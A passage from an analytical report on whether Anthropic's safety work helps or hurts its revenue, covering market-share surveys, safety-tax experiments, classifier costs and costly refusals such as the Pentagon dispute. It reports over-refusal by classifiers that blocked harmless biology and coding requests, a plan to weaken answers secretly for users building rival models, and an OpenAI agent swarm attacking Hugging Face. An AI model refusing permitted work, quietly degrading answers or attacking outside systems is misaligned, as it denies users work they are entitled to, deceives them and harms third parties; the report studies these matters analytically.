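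An older, widely quoted measure comes from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025) gave Anthropic 32% of large companies' use of AI models, OpenAI 25% and Google 20%. It named no source, but the figures match those Menlo had published that summer from a survey of companies' technical leaders. In coding, Claude had 42%. In December 2025 Menlo put Anthropic at 40% of large companies' spending on language models and OpenAI at 27%. Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic's IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI's* lists Menlo among Anthropic's investors. Ramp's payment data, which Menlo does not control, later showed Anthropic ahead too, but by less.

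In an August 2026 survey by the news site VentureBeat, however, Anthropic trailed OpenAI and Google. The survey asked companies which platform they mainly used to build and coordinate AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports that of the 162 companies that named one, 33% named OpenAI's, 24% Google's and only 11% Anthropic's. Only 38% of the 45 companies that had Anthropic's platform made it their main one, against 69% of the 75 that had OpenAI's, though both groups were small.

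| Measure | What it counts | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, mid-2025 | Large companies' use of models | 32% | 25% |
| Menlo Ventures, December 2025 | Large companies' spending on models | 40% | 27% |
| Ramp, April 2026 | Businesses that pay the developer anything | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| VentureBeat, August 2026 | Companies naming its agent platform as their main one | 11% | 33% |
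| Ramp, October 2026 | Businesses that pay the developer anything | 44.8% | 40.6% |

Anthropic leads on measures of how many companies use or pay for its models, but trails on the measure of how many build their systems around its platform. This matters for the argument about safety because we would expect a business that chose Anthropic mainly because it trusted the company's character to build on its platform. In VentureBeat's sample, businesses with Claude were more likely to use it as one tool among several.

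### What customers pay for

In its prospectus, Anthropic says that its reputation for safety attracts businesses. Anthropic has a reason to say this because it is selling shares, but some customers agree, including the clients in finance and health care whom Johnston of Salesforce described to Kahn. It is harder to establish how much of Anthropic's revenue such customers account for, because the spending data points mainly to coding.

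Anthropic trained its models for coding early on, which drew a steady stream of business customers, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. In October 2026, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could classify by department. Kharazian found that the top 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from Ramp's customers, and that most of these businesses are venture-backed firms in technology, finance and technical services.

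Tech Times attributed Anthropic's rise to one product, Claude Code, an agent that writes and changes software. Claude Code's run-rate revenue passed $2.5 billion in February 2026, about 18% of Anthropic's $14 billion total at the time. Coding as a whole must account for a larger share, because Anthropic also earns money when other companies build programming tools on Claude.

Uber's use of Claude Code shows how fast this kind of spending can grow. Between December 2025 and March 2026, the share of Uber's 5,000 engineers using it rose from 32% to 84%. Uber's technology chief, Praveen Neppalli Naga, told The Information that the company spent its whole 2026 AI budget in four months. Tech Times put the monthly cost at $500 to $2,000 per engineer.

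Uber does not appear to have been unusual. In its prospectus, Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much, even after subtracting those who had left. Total revenue over the latest twelve months was about thirteen times that of the previous twelve. If both figures cover the same customers and periods, about two-thirds of Anthropic's current revenue comes from businesses that had already chosen it by September 2025. A reputation for safety could influence which developer a business chooses, but how much its spending then grows depends mostly on how well the model does the work. Safety can contribute to that growth by making the model more reliable, because engineers will hand larger tasks to an agent that follows instructions, but any profit-seeking developer would do that kind of safety work.

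Over 80% of Anthropic's revenue in one quarter came from models less than six months old. This also suggests that customers were paying for performance, because a reputation builds up over years while a new model's advantage can disappear in months. However, many users move to a developer's newest model without deciding to, because it becomes the default, and a newer model can be safer as well as more capable. Relying on recent models for income also means that Anthropic has to keep releasing better ones, which is a difficulty for a company that wants to be free to delay them.

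Mowshowitz linked the summer's slower growth to this dependence. He wrote that Anthropic's models had been weaker in practice for a time, with users disliking several versions of Opus, one of its larger models, while OpenAI's new Astra was impressive. He also mentioned Fable's data-retention issues and claims that customers use less AI in summer. He expected growth to pick up after the release of Opus 5.5, which he considered clearly the best model available. If he is right, Anthropic's sales rise and fall with the relative quality of its models even when its approach to safety stays the same. However, one quarter is weak evidence, and he did not separate the effects of the causes he listed.

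OpenAI's results for the same quarter are more telling. In July a swarm of its agents attacked Hugging Face, yet OpenAI's revenue growth rose from 18% in the second quarter to nearly 50% in the third. It had released competitive models and cut its prices, according to The Straits Times. Some customers may have left because of the attack or may leave when their contracts end, and OpenAI might have grown faster without it. But if many businesses chose a developer mainly for its care towards outsiders, such a serious and well-publicised failure should have slowed sales, and it had no visible effect. The theory of externalities predicts this, since most of OpenAI's customers lost nothing when its agents broke into another company.

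Data on switching gives the same impression. In August, Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026) concluded from Ramp's figures that businesses switch models easily, according to performance, price and constraints on their data. Kharazian wrote in May that development is so fast that it outweighs the usual reasons for staying with a supplier, as The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* reported. He also said Anthropic could lose its lead through high prices, outages or complaints about declining quality, none of which concerns the safety of third parties.

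Safety does better in surveys that ask buyers directly. In 2024 Menlo Ventures asked companies why they had switched models. "Security and safety" came first, at 46%, just ahead of price at 44% and performance at 42%. This is the best survey evidence for Anthropic's position, but it has weaknesses besides Menlo's stake in the company. The three figures are nearly equal. The top answer also covers two different concerns. A manager worried that a supplier might leak customer records and a manager worried about bioweapons would both choose it, and the first worry is surely much more common among buyers. People also tend to give responsible reasons when asked, since doing so is easy.

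A choice experiment would be more convincing. Researchers would show buyers pairs of hypothetical AI products that differ in price, performance and safety features, ask which they would buy, and estimate from their choices how much extra they would pay for each feature. The experiment could also separate features that protect the buyer, such as a guarantee that data stays private, from those that protect others, such as a filter against weapons research. It would then measure v, the value buyers put on a unit of safety in the two-developer illustration, separately for each kind. Ramp's payment data and the surveys by Menlo and VentureBeat cannot measure this value, because they record which supplier a company uses or which reasons it gives, not what it would give up for more safety.

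### Safety grades beside revenue

If safety attracted customers across the industry, developers with better safety records should tend to sell more. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced technology, publishes an index in which outside experts grade developers on their safety practices. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI both received a C+, with Anthropic slightly ahead on points, while Google DeepMind received a C and Meta and Elon Musk's xAI each received a D. No developer scored above a D on its plans for preventing catastrophe from AI that surpasses human abilities.

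Anthropic and OpenAI had the same letter grade at the end of a year in which OpenAI earned almost three times as much as Anthropic. Nine months later, Anthropic was earning 70% more than OpenAI. The success of Claude Code and the quality of successive models can explain both the earlier gap and its reversal, but the small difference in the companies' scores hardly can.

Comparing the two with the lower-graded developers is harder. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so their total revenue doesn't show how well their AI models sell. Ramp's data covers SpaceXAI, as Musk's developer is now called. Only 6.3% of Ramp's businesses paid it in October 2026, far fewer than paid Anthropic or OpenAI, which fits the idea that safer developers sell more. But its share had risen by 2.2 percentage points in a month, twice Anthropic's gain, and Kharazian reported that it was the fastest-growing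 software company in all of Ramp's data. He credited its coding product, a popular consumer agent and its large computing capacity. A developer with a poor safety grade was growing quickly in the same way Anthropic had. Fast growth is easier from a small base, though, so this does not show that a low grade helps.

Revenue could also lead to better safety grades, since a developer with more money can afford more safety researchers, more testing and better documentation. Even a strong link between grades and sales would therefore not show that safety attracts customers, and there are too few developers to establish such a link.

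### What one company without a control group cannot show

Measuring how safety affected Anthropic's revenue would require a comparison with a version of the company that spent less on safety but had the same founders, investors, chips and coding models. That version cannot be observed. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If the other version would have earned, hypothetically, $14 billion, safety added $3 billion to Anthropic's revenue. If it would have earned $20 billion, safety reduced Anthropic's revenue by $3 billion, and if it would have earned $17 billion, safety made no net difference. Anthropic's published accounts would be the same in all three cases.

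Anthropic also differs from its rivals in many ways besides safety. It concentrated on businesses while OpenAI built a mass-market product, it specialised in coding early, and it sells through the largest cloud companies, two of which are among its main investors. Its founders had held senior positions at OpenAI. Any of these differences could explain its success, but they are hard to separate from its safety work because some of them share an origin with it. For example, Amodei's argument about recruitment implies that the company's mission may have attracted the researchers who made its models good at coding. Safety would then have helped the company commercially even if no customer cared about it, and a survey of buyers would miss the effect.

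People discuss Anthropic as a test case because it succeeded, which creates a further bias. A safety-minded developer that failed, or never raised enough money to train a frontier model, would attract much less attention. Estimating how often safety-minded developers succeed would require counting those as well.

Anthropic's success is still enough to disprove the view that no developer with a serious safety programme could reach the front of the market, provided that its programme counts as serious. That is also enough to establish the weakest of the four claims, that careful development and commercial success can go together. The stronger claims need evidence about why customers chose Anthropic and how other developers fared.

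Differences within Anthropic's business could provide some of the missing comparison. If its reputation for safety drew customers, it should do better with banks and hospitals than with software start-ups, after allowing for how much each uses AI for coding. Another test would be to compare sales before and after Anthropic tightened a safeguard while the model and price stayed the same.

Anthropic estimates in its prospectus that between 5% and 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 to $2.3 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms, according to The Indian Express. It keeps earning from these customers while it investigates, then restricts or blocks them, so better enforcement would end some of that income sooner. Anthropic expects the share to fall as its enforcement improves, but is uncertain how much this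 will reduce its growth. Some violations, such as reselling access, can be harmless to the public, but a more careful Anthropic would not have earned the revenue that came from dangerous use.

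## Experiments that measure what safety work costs a model

Researchers can test a model with and without a safety method, whereas they can't observe a version of Anthropic that spent less on safety. *SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a way of training models to be safe, defines the "safety tax" as the drop in a model's score on reasoning tests after safety training. If the score stays the same or rises, there is no tax.

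A safety method can lower a model's test scores, make it refuse harmless requests, increase the computing it uses for each answer, or delay its release because the method takes time to develop. Most experiments measure one or two of these effects. Delay is the hardest to measure because experiments usually test the versions with and without the method at the same time.

### Early results on large models

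In Anthropic's first experiments, safety work reduced the performance of large models very little. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tested a light method, placing a text of about 4,600 words before each request. The text contained 14 invented conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. Their models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, and a rough measure of its size). On two tests of writing Python code, the small models did worse with the text than without it, while the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better. On Lambada, a test of language prediction, models of every size did slightly worse with the text. The researchers warned that stronger methods might still reduce performance.

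*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) measured how training on human preferences affected a model's other abilities. Paid workers compared pairs of answers and chose the more helpful or, when they were trying to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful. A second model learned to predict these choices, and its predictions guided the assistant's training. Small models then did worse on general language tests, a loss described in the paper as "severe". The two largest models did better than before without worked examples and equally well with them. The training also improved the programming of models already specialised in code, which matters for Anthropic because it now earns much of its money from programmers.

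These results are weaker evidence about safety than they look, because Bai and colleagues compared their assistants with raw models that only continue a text, and training for helpfulness alone might have produced the whole gain. To isolate the effect of harmlessness training, one would compare a model trained for both goals with a model trained only to be helpful, on the same capability tests. The two goals conflict. A model trained only to predict which answers were helpful did much worse than chance at picking the harmless ones, and a model trained only to predict which were harmless did much worse than chance at picking the helpful ones. Among models trained on a mixture of both, larger ones handled the two goals better.

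### The tax on reasoning models

Since late 2024, developers have trained models to write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how safety training affects these reasoning models. They trained s1.1-32B, an openly available model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals, going through the set five times. They tried two sets of refusals, DirectRefusal, which puts the same short piece of reasoning before every refusal, and SafeChain, which reasons at length before responding.

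The researchers measured reasoning by averaging the model's scores on competition mathematics (AIME24 and MATH500) and graduate-level science (GPQA). They measured harm by asking the model 1,000 harmful questions it had not seen and counting the share it answered harmfully.

| Stage of training | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
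| After safety training with DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After safety training with SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Reasoning training made the model more capable but also much more likely to help with harmful requests. Safety training with DirectRefusal almost eliminated the harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than it was before reasoning training. Safety training with SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7 points and removed only half of the harmful answers.

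The results varied between models. With SafeChain, DeepSeek32B, another reasoning model, lost only 1 point on GPQA, or two questions out of 198, but it still gave harmful answers 42% of the time, down from 51%. LIMO32B lost 8 points and became no safer. Some of these differences are small enough to be noise. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so s1.1-32B's drop from 40% to 30% on it was a difference of three problems.

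Model size cannot explain why Huang and colleagues found that safety training reduced capability while Bai and colleagues found a gain, because Huang's 32-billion-parameter model falls between the two sizes that gained in Bai's 2022 study. The training data is a more likely reason. Bai and colleagues mixed harmlessness data with a large amount of helpfulness data, whereas Huang and colleagues trained a finished model only on harmful questions. Five rounds of short refusals probably taught the model to stop thinking early, including about mathematics. Commercial developers have good reason to avoid such a crude method. The study is therefore better evidence that safety training can greatly reduce capability when done badly than that it must do so.

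Later work partly supports this reading. Huang and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek32B lost little because SafeChain's examples came from a closely related model and so resembled DeepSeek32B's own reasoning. *ThinkSafe* (2026) builds on a similar idea. It steers a model into refusing harmful requests in its own words, then trains the model on those refusals. The researchers report a good balance of safety and reasoning on two families of open models. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews other remedies, such as freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning while the rest of the model learns to refuse. *SAVeR²* chooses training examples of moderate difficulty and rewards answers that a checker can verify.

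Each of these papers promotes its own method, so their optimism should be discounted somewhat. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) found that earlier remedies reduced the loss to a slight one. The survey also defines the safety tax as something that safety training "will inevitably" cause, which rules out by definition the tax-free training that newer methods aim for. Overall, the tax on open reasoning models appears to have been shrinking but may not have reached zero. Outsiders cannot run the same test on Claude because they have no access to the model as it was before its safety training.

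### What Anthropic's classifiers cost to run

Researchers can learn more about classifiers, the separate models that screen Claude's conversations for misuse. Buyers have little reason to pay for this protection, so its cost matters more to Anthropic's argument than the cost of making Claude reliable.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested an early version of classifiers that block requests for help with chemical weapons. With the classifiers on, Claude refused over 95% of attempts to trick it, compared with 14% without them. Answering users took 23.7% more computing, and the share of requests refused on Anthropic's own website and apps rose by 0.38 percentage points.

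*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor version, in which a check that needs very little computing covers every conversation and passes only the suspicious ones to a more powerful classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing at about 1% and false refusals at 0.05% of harmless requests. The fortyfold saving that the researchers advertise is relative to a heavier intermediate design, not to the 2025 version. For every $1 billion that Anthropic spends on answering customers, the first version would have added $237 million and the successor would add about $10 million. All these figures come from Anthropic, and the 1% applies to Opus 4, one of its larger models. The same classifier would add proportionally more to the cost of a small model.

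If protecting outsiders always reduced capability this little, a developer that did it would lose little market share to competitors. In the illustration with two developers, if the careful one had given up one unit of capability instead of 20, it would have kept 49.7% of the market instead of 44%, even with buyers who placed no value on safety.

However, safety measures limit a model's usefulness more when the model is more dangerous. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public version of a model whose hacking abilities it considered too dangerous for general release. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and that it made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Blocked requests go to a weaker Claude model or, for some business users,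 are refused outright. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* (2026). A journalist triggered the classifiers by asking "What is protein?", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*.

*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* collects results from outside testers. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, found that a weaker model answered in Fable 5's place on about 8% of the firm's tasks. Vals AI, another testing firm, scored Fable 5 first with the weaker model answering the blocked questions, then with every refusal counted as a failure. The score fell from 75.14% to 74.92% on the firm's overall index, and from 93.18% to 55.56% on GPQA's science questions, where Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th.

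An average therefore hides how unevenly safeguards affect users. Most of Anthropic's customers would hardly notice a difference of a fifth of a point, while a biologist could find the product close to useless. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut biology-related blocks by about 85%, but Fable still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, so professional biologists could not rely on it. Safeguards also affected programmers, whose spending matters far more to the company. A cybersecurity classifier that Anthropic added at the end of June flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding.

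A test of biological screening suggests that better models can reduce false refusals without giving up much protection. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked three Claude models to judge whether biological sequences were hazardous. Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 82.8% of the toxins and 37.6% of the harmless sequences. Opus 4.8 refused 76.4% of the toxins but only 6.6% of the harmless sequences, and the older Haiku 4.5 refused to engage with none of either. (Even refusing a toxin is not clearly a success here, since the task was to screen for danger.)

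Anthropic had also planned to weaken Fable's answers, without telling users, when they asked for help developing frontier language models. After an outcry, it agreed within about a day to tell users when this happened. Understanding AI suspected that the company wanted to hinder competitors, especially in China. If so, the restriction also served Anthropic's commercial interest, and a benchmark that counts the weaker answers as an effect of safety work overstates how much that work reduces the model's performance.

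### How much developers say they spend on safety

The share of its resources that a developer devotes to safety shows how much it is willing to give up for safety overall, but only if the developer counts honestly. Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* in September 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), the company estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research and development computing in the week of 13 to 20 July. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reported the share as 6% to 12%, depending on the type of research, but EconoTimes gives 12% as the share of computing that went to AI-driven research. The 6% figure is therefore safer to use.

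The 6% is a share of research computing, not of everything Anthropic spends. Josh You reported in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. Even if the 6% applied to all of it, safety research would have cost about $600 million that quarter, and the true amount must be lower because much of the computing serves customers. The 6% also covers only one week in July, which may not be typical.

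Staff numbers are harder to find. Epoch AI, a research group, divides Anthropic's spending into computing for research, other computing and everything else, but it cannot separate staff costs and has no category for safety. Anthropic says it doubled the number of people working on cybersecurity safeguards in the month before Fable 5's launch by moving staff from other teams. It gave no totals, so the share of staff involved is unknown.

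In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a new team working on the control of superhuman AI. It dissolved the team less than a year later. The 20% is not comparable with Anthropic's 6%, because it was a promised share of a fixed stock of computing power, while the 6% measures what researchers used. Developers can also choose which work to call safety. Work that makes a model follow instructions could count as either safety or product development, and reclassifying it would change the safety share even if researchers did the same work.

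Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that developers log every computing job with its purpose and let auditors check the logs. They think the error could be about 6% if developers try to cheat, even with strong auditing. That is as large as the entire share Anthropic reported for safety, so such an audit might confirm a big shift towards safety, but today's figure would be hard to verify.

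### What the experiments leave out

Training a model to be helpful improves the product for its buyer, and experiments on this training have found both gains and losses. Refusal training and classifiers mainly protect third parties, and researchers have measured their drawbacks in some detail. The experiments leave out restraint entirely, along with much of the rest of a safety programme, including research that may never reach a product, tests for dangerous capabilities, and the investigation of misuse.

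Comparing a model with and without a safeguard shows how much the safeguard reduces the model's performance, but not how long it took to build. Huang and colleagues needed 10 to 15 minutes of training on eight chips to add refusals to their model, while Anthropic spent weeks rewriting and retraining a single biology classifier. If a developer waits for such work before releasing a model, the delay can hurt the developer far more than the loss in performance.

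Suppose a model would earn $100 million a month for six months before a newer one replaced it. Spending 1% of that income on classifiers would cost $6 million. If safety work delayed the model by two months and its replacement still arrived on the original date, the developer would lose $200 million, less whatever customers spent on its older models in the meantime. Such a short sales period is realistic for Anthropic, which earns most of its revenue from its newest models.

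The source of the computing used for safety research also matters. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its computing among capability research, safety research and customers. Taking computing from customers reduces their service but doesn't delay new capabilities, whereas taking it from capability research does. Under Gan's main assumptions, doing extra safety research with computing taken from customers, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Slowing capability research as well lowers it by at most one more percentage point. These percentages depend on how quickly safety research is assumed to produce results, which nobody knows, but the model shows that a developer can devote much of its computing to safety without falling behind technically if it accepts lower sales.

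Classifiers can also let a company release a model sooner. Anthropic says it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked because waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed the public release by weeks or months. Comparing Fable 5 with and without classifiers would show the answers biologists lost, but not the revenue from everyone else who could use the model sooner.

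## Occasions when caution cost Anthropic sales or time

Anthropic's claim that a careful developer can succeed is tested most severely when caution conflicts with sales. If Anthropic refuses a contract or holds back a finished model, it gives up money that a less careful rival could earn.

These cases are hard to interpret. Anthropic's revenue has grown so fast that a loss of several hundred million dollars would not be visible in its accounts. Some losses resulted from government orders, which show what the company loses when a model is unavailable, but not how much it was willing to give up. The known cases are probably also a skewed sample, because Anthropic has reason to publicise the sales it refused and little reason to publicise the times it went ahead despite doubts.

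### Holding back the first Claude

In the summer of 2022, Anthropic had about 50 employees and a working chatbot, Claude, and staff were debating on Slack whether to release it. *Anthropic* (Singh, 2026) reports that some of them worried that if Claude succeeded, other developers would rush out their own chatbots and might test them less. Amodei shared enough of this worry to keep Claude private, though nobody outside the company forced him to.

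The delay did not stop the race, as OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Perrigo later wrote that the delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. That is a journalist's judgement about something that never happened, and it could be too high, because Anthropic might not have been able to pay for the computing that a hit chatbot needs. Sam Bankman-Fried had led a $580 million investment in Anthropic that April, but his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed 19 days before ChatGPT came out. But OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $8.5 billion higher than Anthropic's. If a quarter of that gap came from launching first, Anthropic would have lost about $2 billion in revenue in that year alone.

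Once ChatGPT was out, keeping Claude private could do little to slow OpenAI down, and Anthropic reached users through other companies' products. When it formally introduced Claude in March 2023, partners including the workspace company Notion and the search engine DuckDuckGo had been testing it for months. Sales to businesses later became the core of the company, but Anthropic didn't delay Claude for that purpose, and it could still have sold to businesses after an earlier launch. This weakens the argument that the delay helped by steering Anthropic away from a consumer market that is expensive to serve. Anthropic's fastest growth came years later, with models that were good at coding.

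Two years after the decision, Amodei told TIME, "I suspect it was the right thing to do." He also complained to Perrigo that the market punishes responsible companies, so he presumably meant that the decision was ethically right, not that it was profitable.

### Refusing the Pentagon two uses of Claude

In 2026 the Pentagon demanded "all lawful use" of Claude, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic did not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. It already held a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026).

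On 27 February President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, meaning that relying on its products could endanger national security. The Pentagon then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

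Anthropic's refusal alone put one $200 million contract at risk. The government's chosen penalty, the designation, threatened sales to companies that had no part in the dispute. Hegseth had also declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do business with Anthropic. A full ban of this kind would be "a death blow", according to one assessment in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic’s AI Business*.

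Anthropic sued in March, and its executives estimated in court filings how much damage the Pentagon's blacklisting could do. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* (2026) lists their figures.

| Executive | What was at risk | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| Krishna Rao, chief financial officer | Anthropic's total revenue in 2026 | Multiple billions of dollars |
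| Krishna Rao | Sales to defence contractors and others dependent on the Pentagon | 50% to 100% |
| Thiyagu Ramasamy, head of public sector | Annual recurring revenue from existing and expected Pentagon contracts | More than $150 million |
| Thiyagu Ramasamy | Expected annual recurring revenue from the whole public sector | Much or all of more than $500 million |
| Paul Smith, chief commercial officer | Future sales through a partner that switched to a rival's model | More than $100 million |
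| Paul Smith | Disrupted negotiations with financial institutions | About $180 million |

Rao's and Ramasamy's figures are forecasts, whereas Smith described events that had already happened. Besides the losses in the table, one customer paused a $15 million contract, and a financial technology company cut another from $10 million to $5 million because of the dispute. Smith's examples total about $300 million, more than the Pentagon contract. Anthropic may have recovered some of that, since a disrupted negotiation can still end in a sale. The executives also had reason to stress the worst case, because a company asking a court to suspend a government decision usually has to show that it would otherwise suffer harm that money could not repair later.

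Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the next quarter and reached $17 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, Smith's $300 million is less than two days' sales. This growth disproves the prediction of a death blow but not Rao's estimate, because Anthropic took in about $33 billion in nine months and might otherwise have taken in $36 billion.

Anthropic's growth also had causes that predate the dispute. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* noted that the company had started the year with surging sales and several viral products. The Pentagon's formal order was also much narrower than Hegseth's post, covering only contractors' work for the Pentagon, so most corporate customers never had to choose between Claude and the US military. By the autumn Anthropic was less definite about the damage. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions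 could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported that the company's draft prospectus said it "may" suffer material revenue losses from these events.

The refusal could also have won customers, especially individuals who admired it. A jump in consumer sign-ups would be weak evidence of this, because Anthropic's products were already spreading quickly. A better test would compare sign-ups and cancellations for Claude and rival chatbots in the weeks before and after 27 February. The possible gain is also limited, because most revenue comes from customers who pay by usage. Subscriptions and everything else brought in at most about $3.3 billion in the first half of 2026. If admiration for the refusal had raised that income by a tenth, a generous assumption, the gain would have been about $300 million, roughly the same as the losses Smith listed.

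#### The state of the litigation

The government used two laws against Anthropic, which challenged each in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that one of the laws did not cover the company's conduct and that the supply chain risk designation was unconstitutional retaliation against the company for speaking out about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

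On 25 September, however, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law, which covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product's design or operation. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic had done so by training Claude to decline certain tasks, and that the government did not need to prove a bad motive. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, he thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defence system supported by Claude would "fail to engage" when needed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to punish an American company for openly building safety restrictions into its product.

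Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation stands in the meantime, and The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) advises defence contractors to keep treating it as binding.

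Under the majority's reasoning, the quality that businesses say they like in Claude, that it reliably keeps to the limits built into it, counts as a security risk. A bank wants those limits, but a military customer that expects to decide on every lawful use sees them as a defect. If the ruling stands, any developer that trains such limits into a model and sells it to the US government risks the same treatment, so this restraint may become more expensive for Anthropic's rivals too.

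### Limiting access to Mythos Preview

Anthropic chose in April 2026 to offer Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking abilities. On 2 June it extended the access programme, Glasswing, to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, in sectors such as power, water and health care. *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift*, a blog post by eido-askayo (2026), reports that Anthropic expected many other companies might have models this capable within 6 to 12 months and might release them without similar safeguards. If so, Anthropic was restricting access to the model during the months when it would have faced the least competition.

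Nobody outside Anthropic can say what a general release would have earned. Customers move quickly to Anthropic's newest models, but some of the money would have come out of spending on other Claude models. Suppose that Mythos Preview would have brought in $1 billion a month, and that customers would have taken $600 million of it from their spending on other versions of Claude. Two months of restriction, roughly the time until Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, would then have cost $800 million. (These figures are invented.)

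Anthropic's revenue more than doubled during the quarter in which it restricted Mythos Preview, so it could afford the restriction. The restriction may also have cost less than it seems. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) noted that Anthropic has warned investors it may not secure enough computing to serve its customers. A company short of chips gives up little revenue by withholding a large model if it can use the same chips to serve other paying customers. News that the model was too dangerous to sell also advertised Anthropic's technical ability. And if criminals had used a publicly released version in a wave of attacks, Anthropic could have faced lawsuits and new restrictions, which even a purely commercial company would want to avoid.

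### The suspension of Fable 5 and its data rules

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's two newest models. Anthropic switched both off for every customer to be sure of complying, and restored them after the department lifted the restrictions. People sometimes list this suspension among the costs of Anthropic's approach to safety, but it was a response to a government order rather than a choice to be cautious. Fortune (2026) treated it and the Pentagon dispute as part of the same feud with the government. If Anthropic's refusal in February made officials more willing to act in June, the refusal contributed to the cost of the suspension. But the government might have restricted models with these hacking abilities no matter which company had made them.

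The suspension is weak evidence of how much Anthropic loses when its best model is unavailable. Fable 5 had only just come out, so few customers can have depended on it, and they could still use older Claude models. Revenue for the quarter rose sharply despite the suspension. The lasting damage may be to customers' confidence that a product they build on will stay available. Anthropic warned in its draft prospectus that the government could take similar action again and that this could seriously harm its reputation.

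Fable 5's data-retention rules, which set how long Anthropic keeps customers' requests and the model's answers, also put off some customers. Law firms and hospitals often want their suppliers to keep nothing. Keeping the data longer helps investigators find misuse that a single conversation would not reveal, such as an attacker splitting a task into many innocent-looking requests. Mowshowitz listed the model's data-retention issues among possible reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter, and the company discusses them in its prospectus.

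To the extent that Anthropic kept data to catch misuse, it reduced its buyers' privacy to protect outsiders. Buyers who mostly want their own data kept safe would see this safeguard as a drawback of Claude. The size of the effect is unknown, since the other causes Mowshowitz listed could explain the slowdown without it.

### Pauses in training and release

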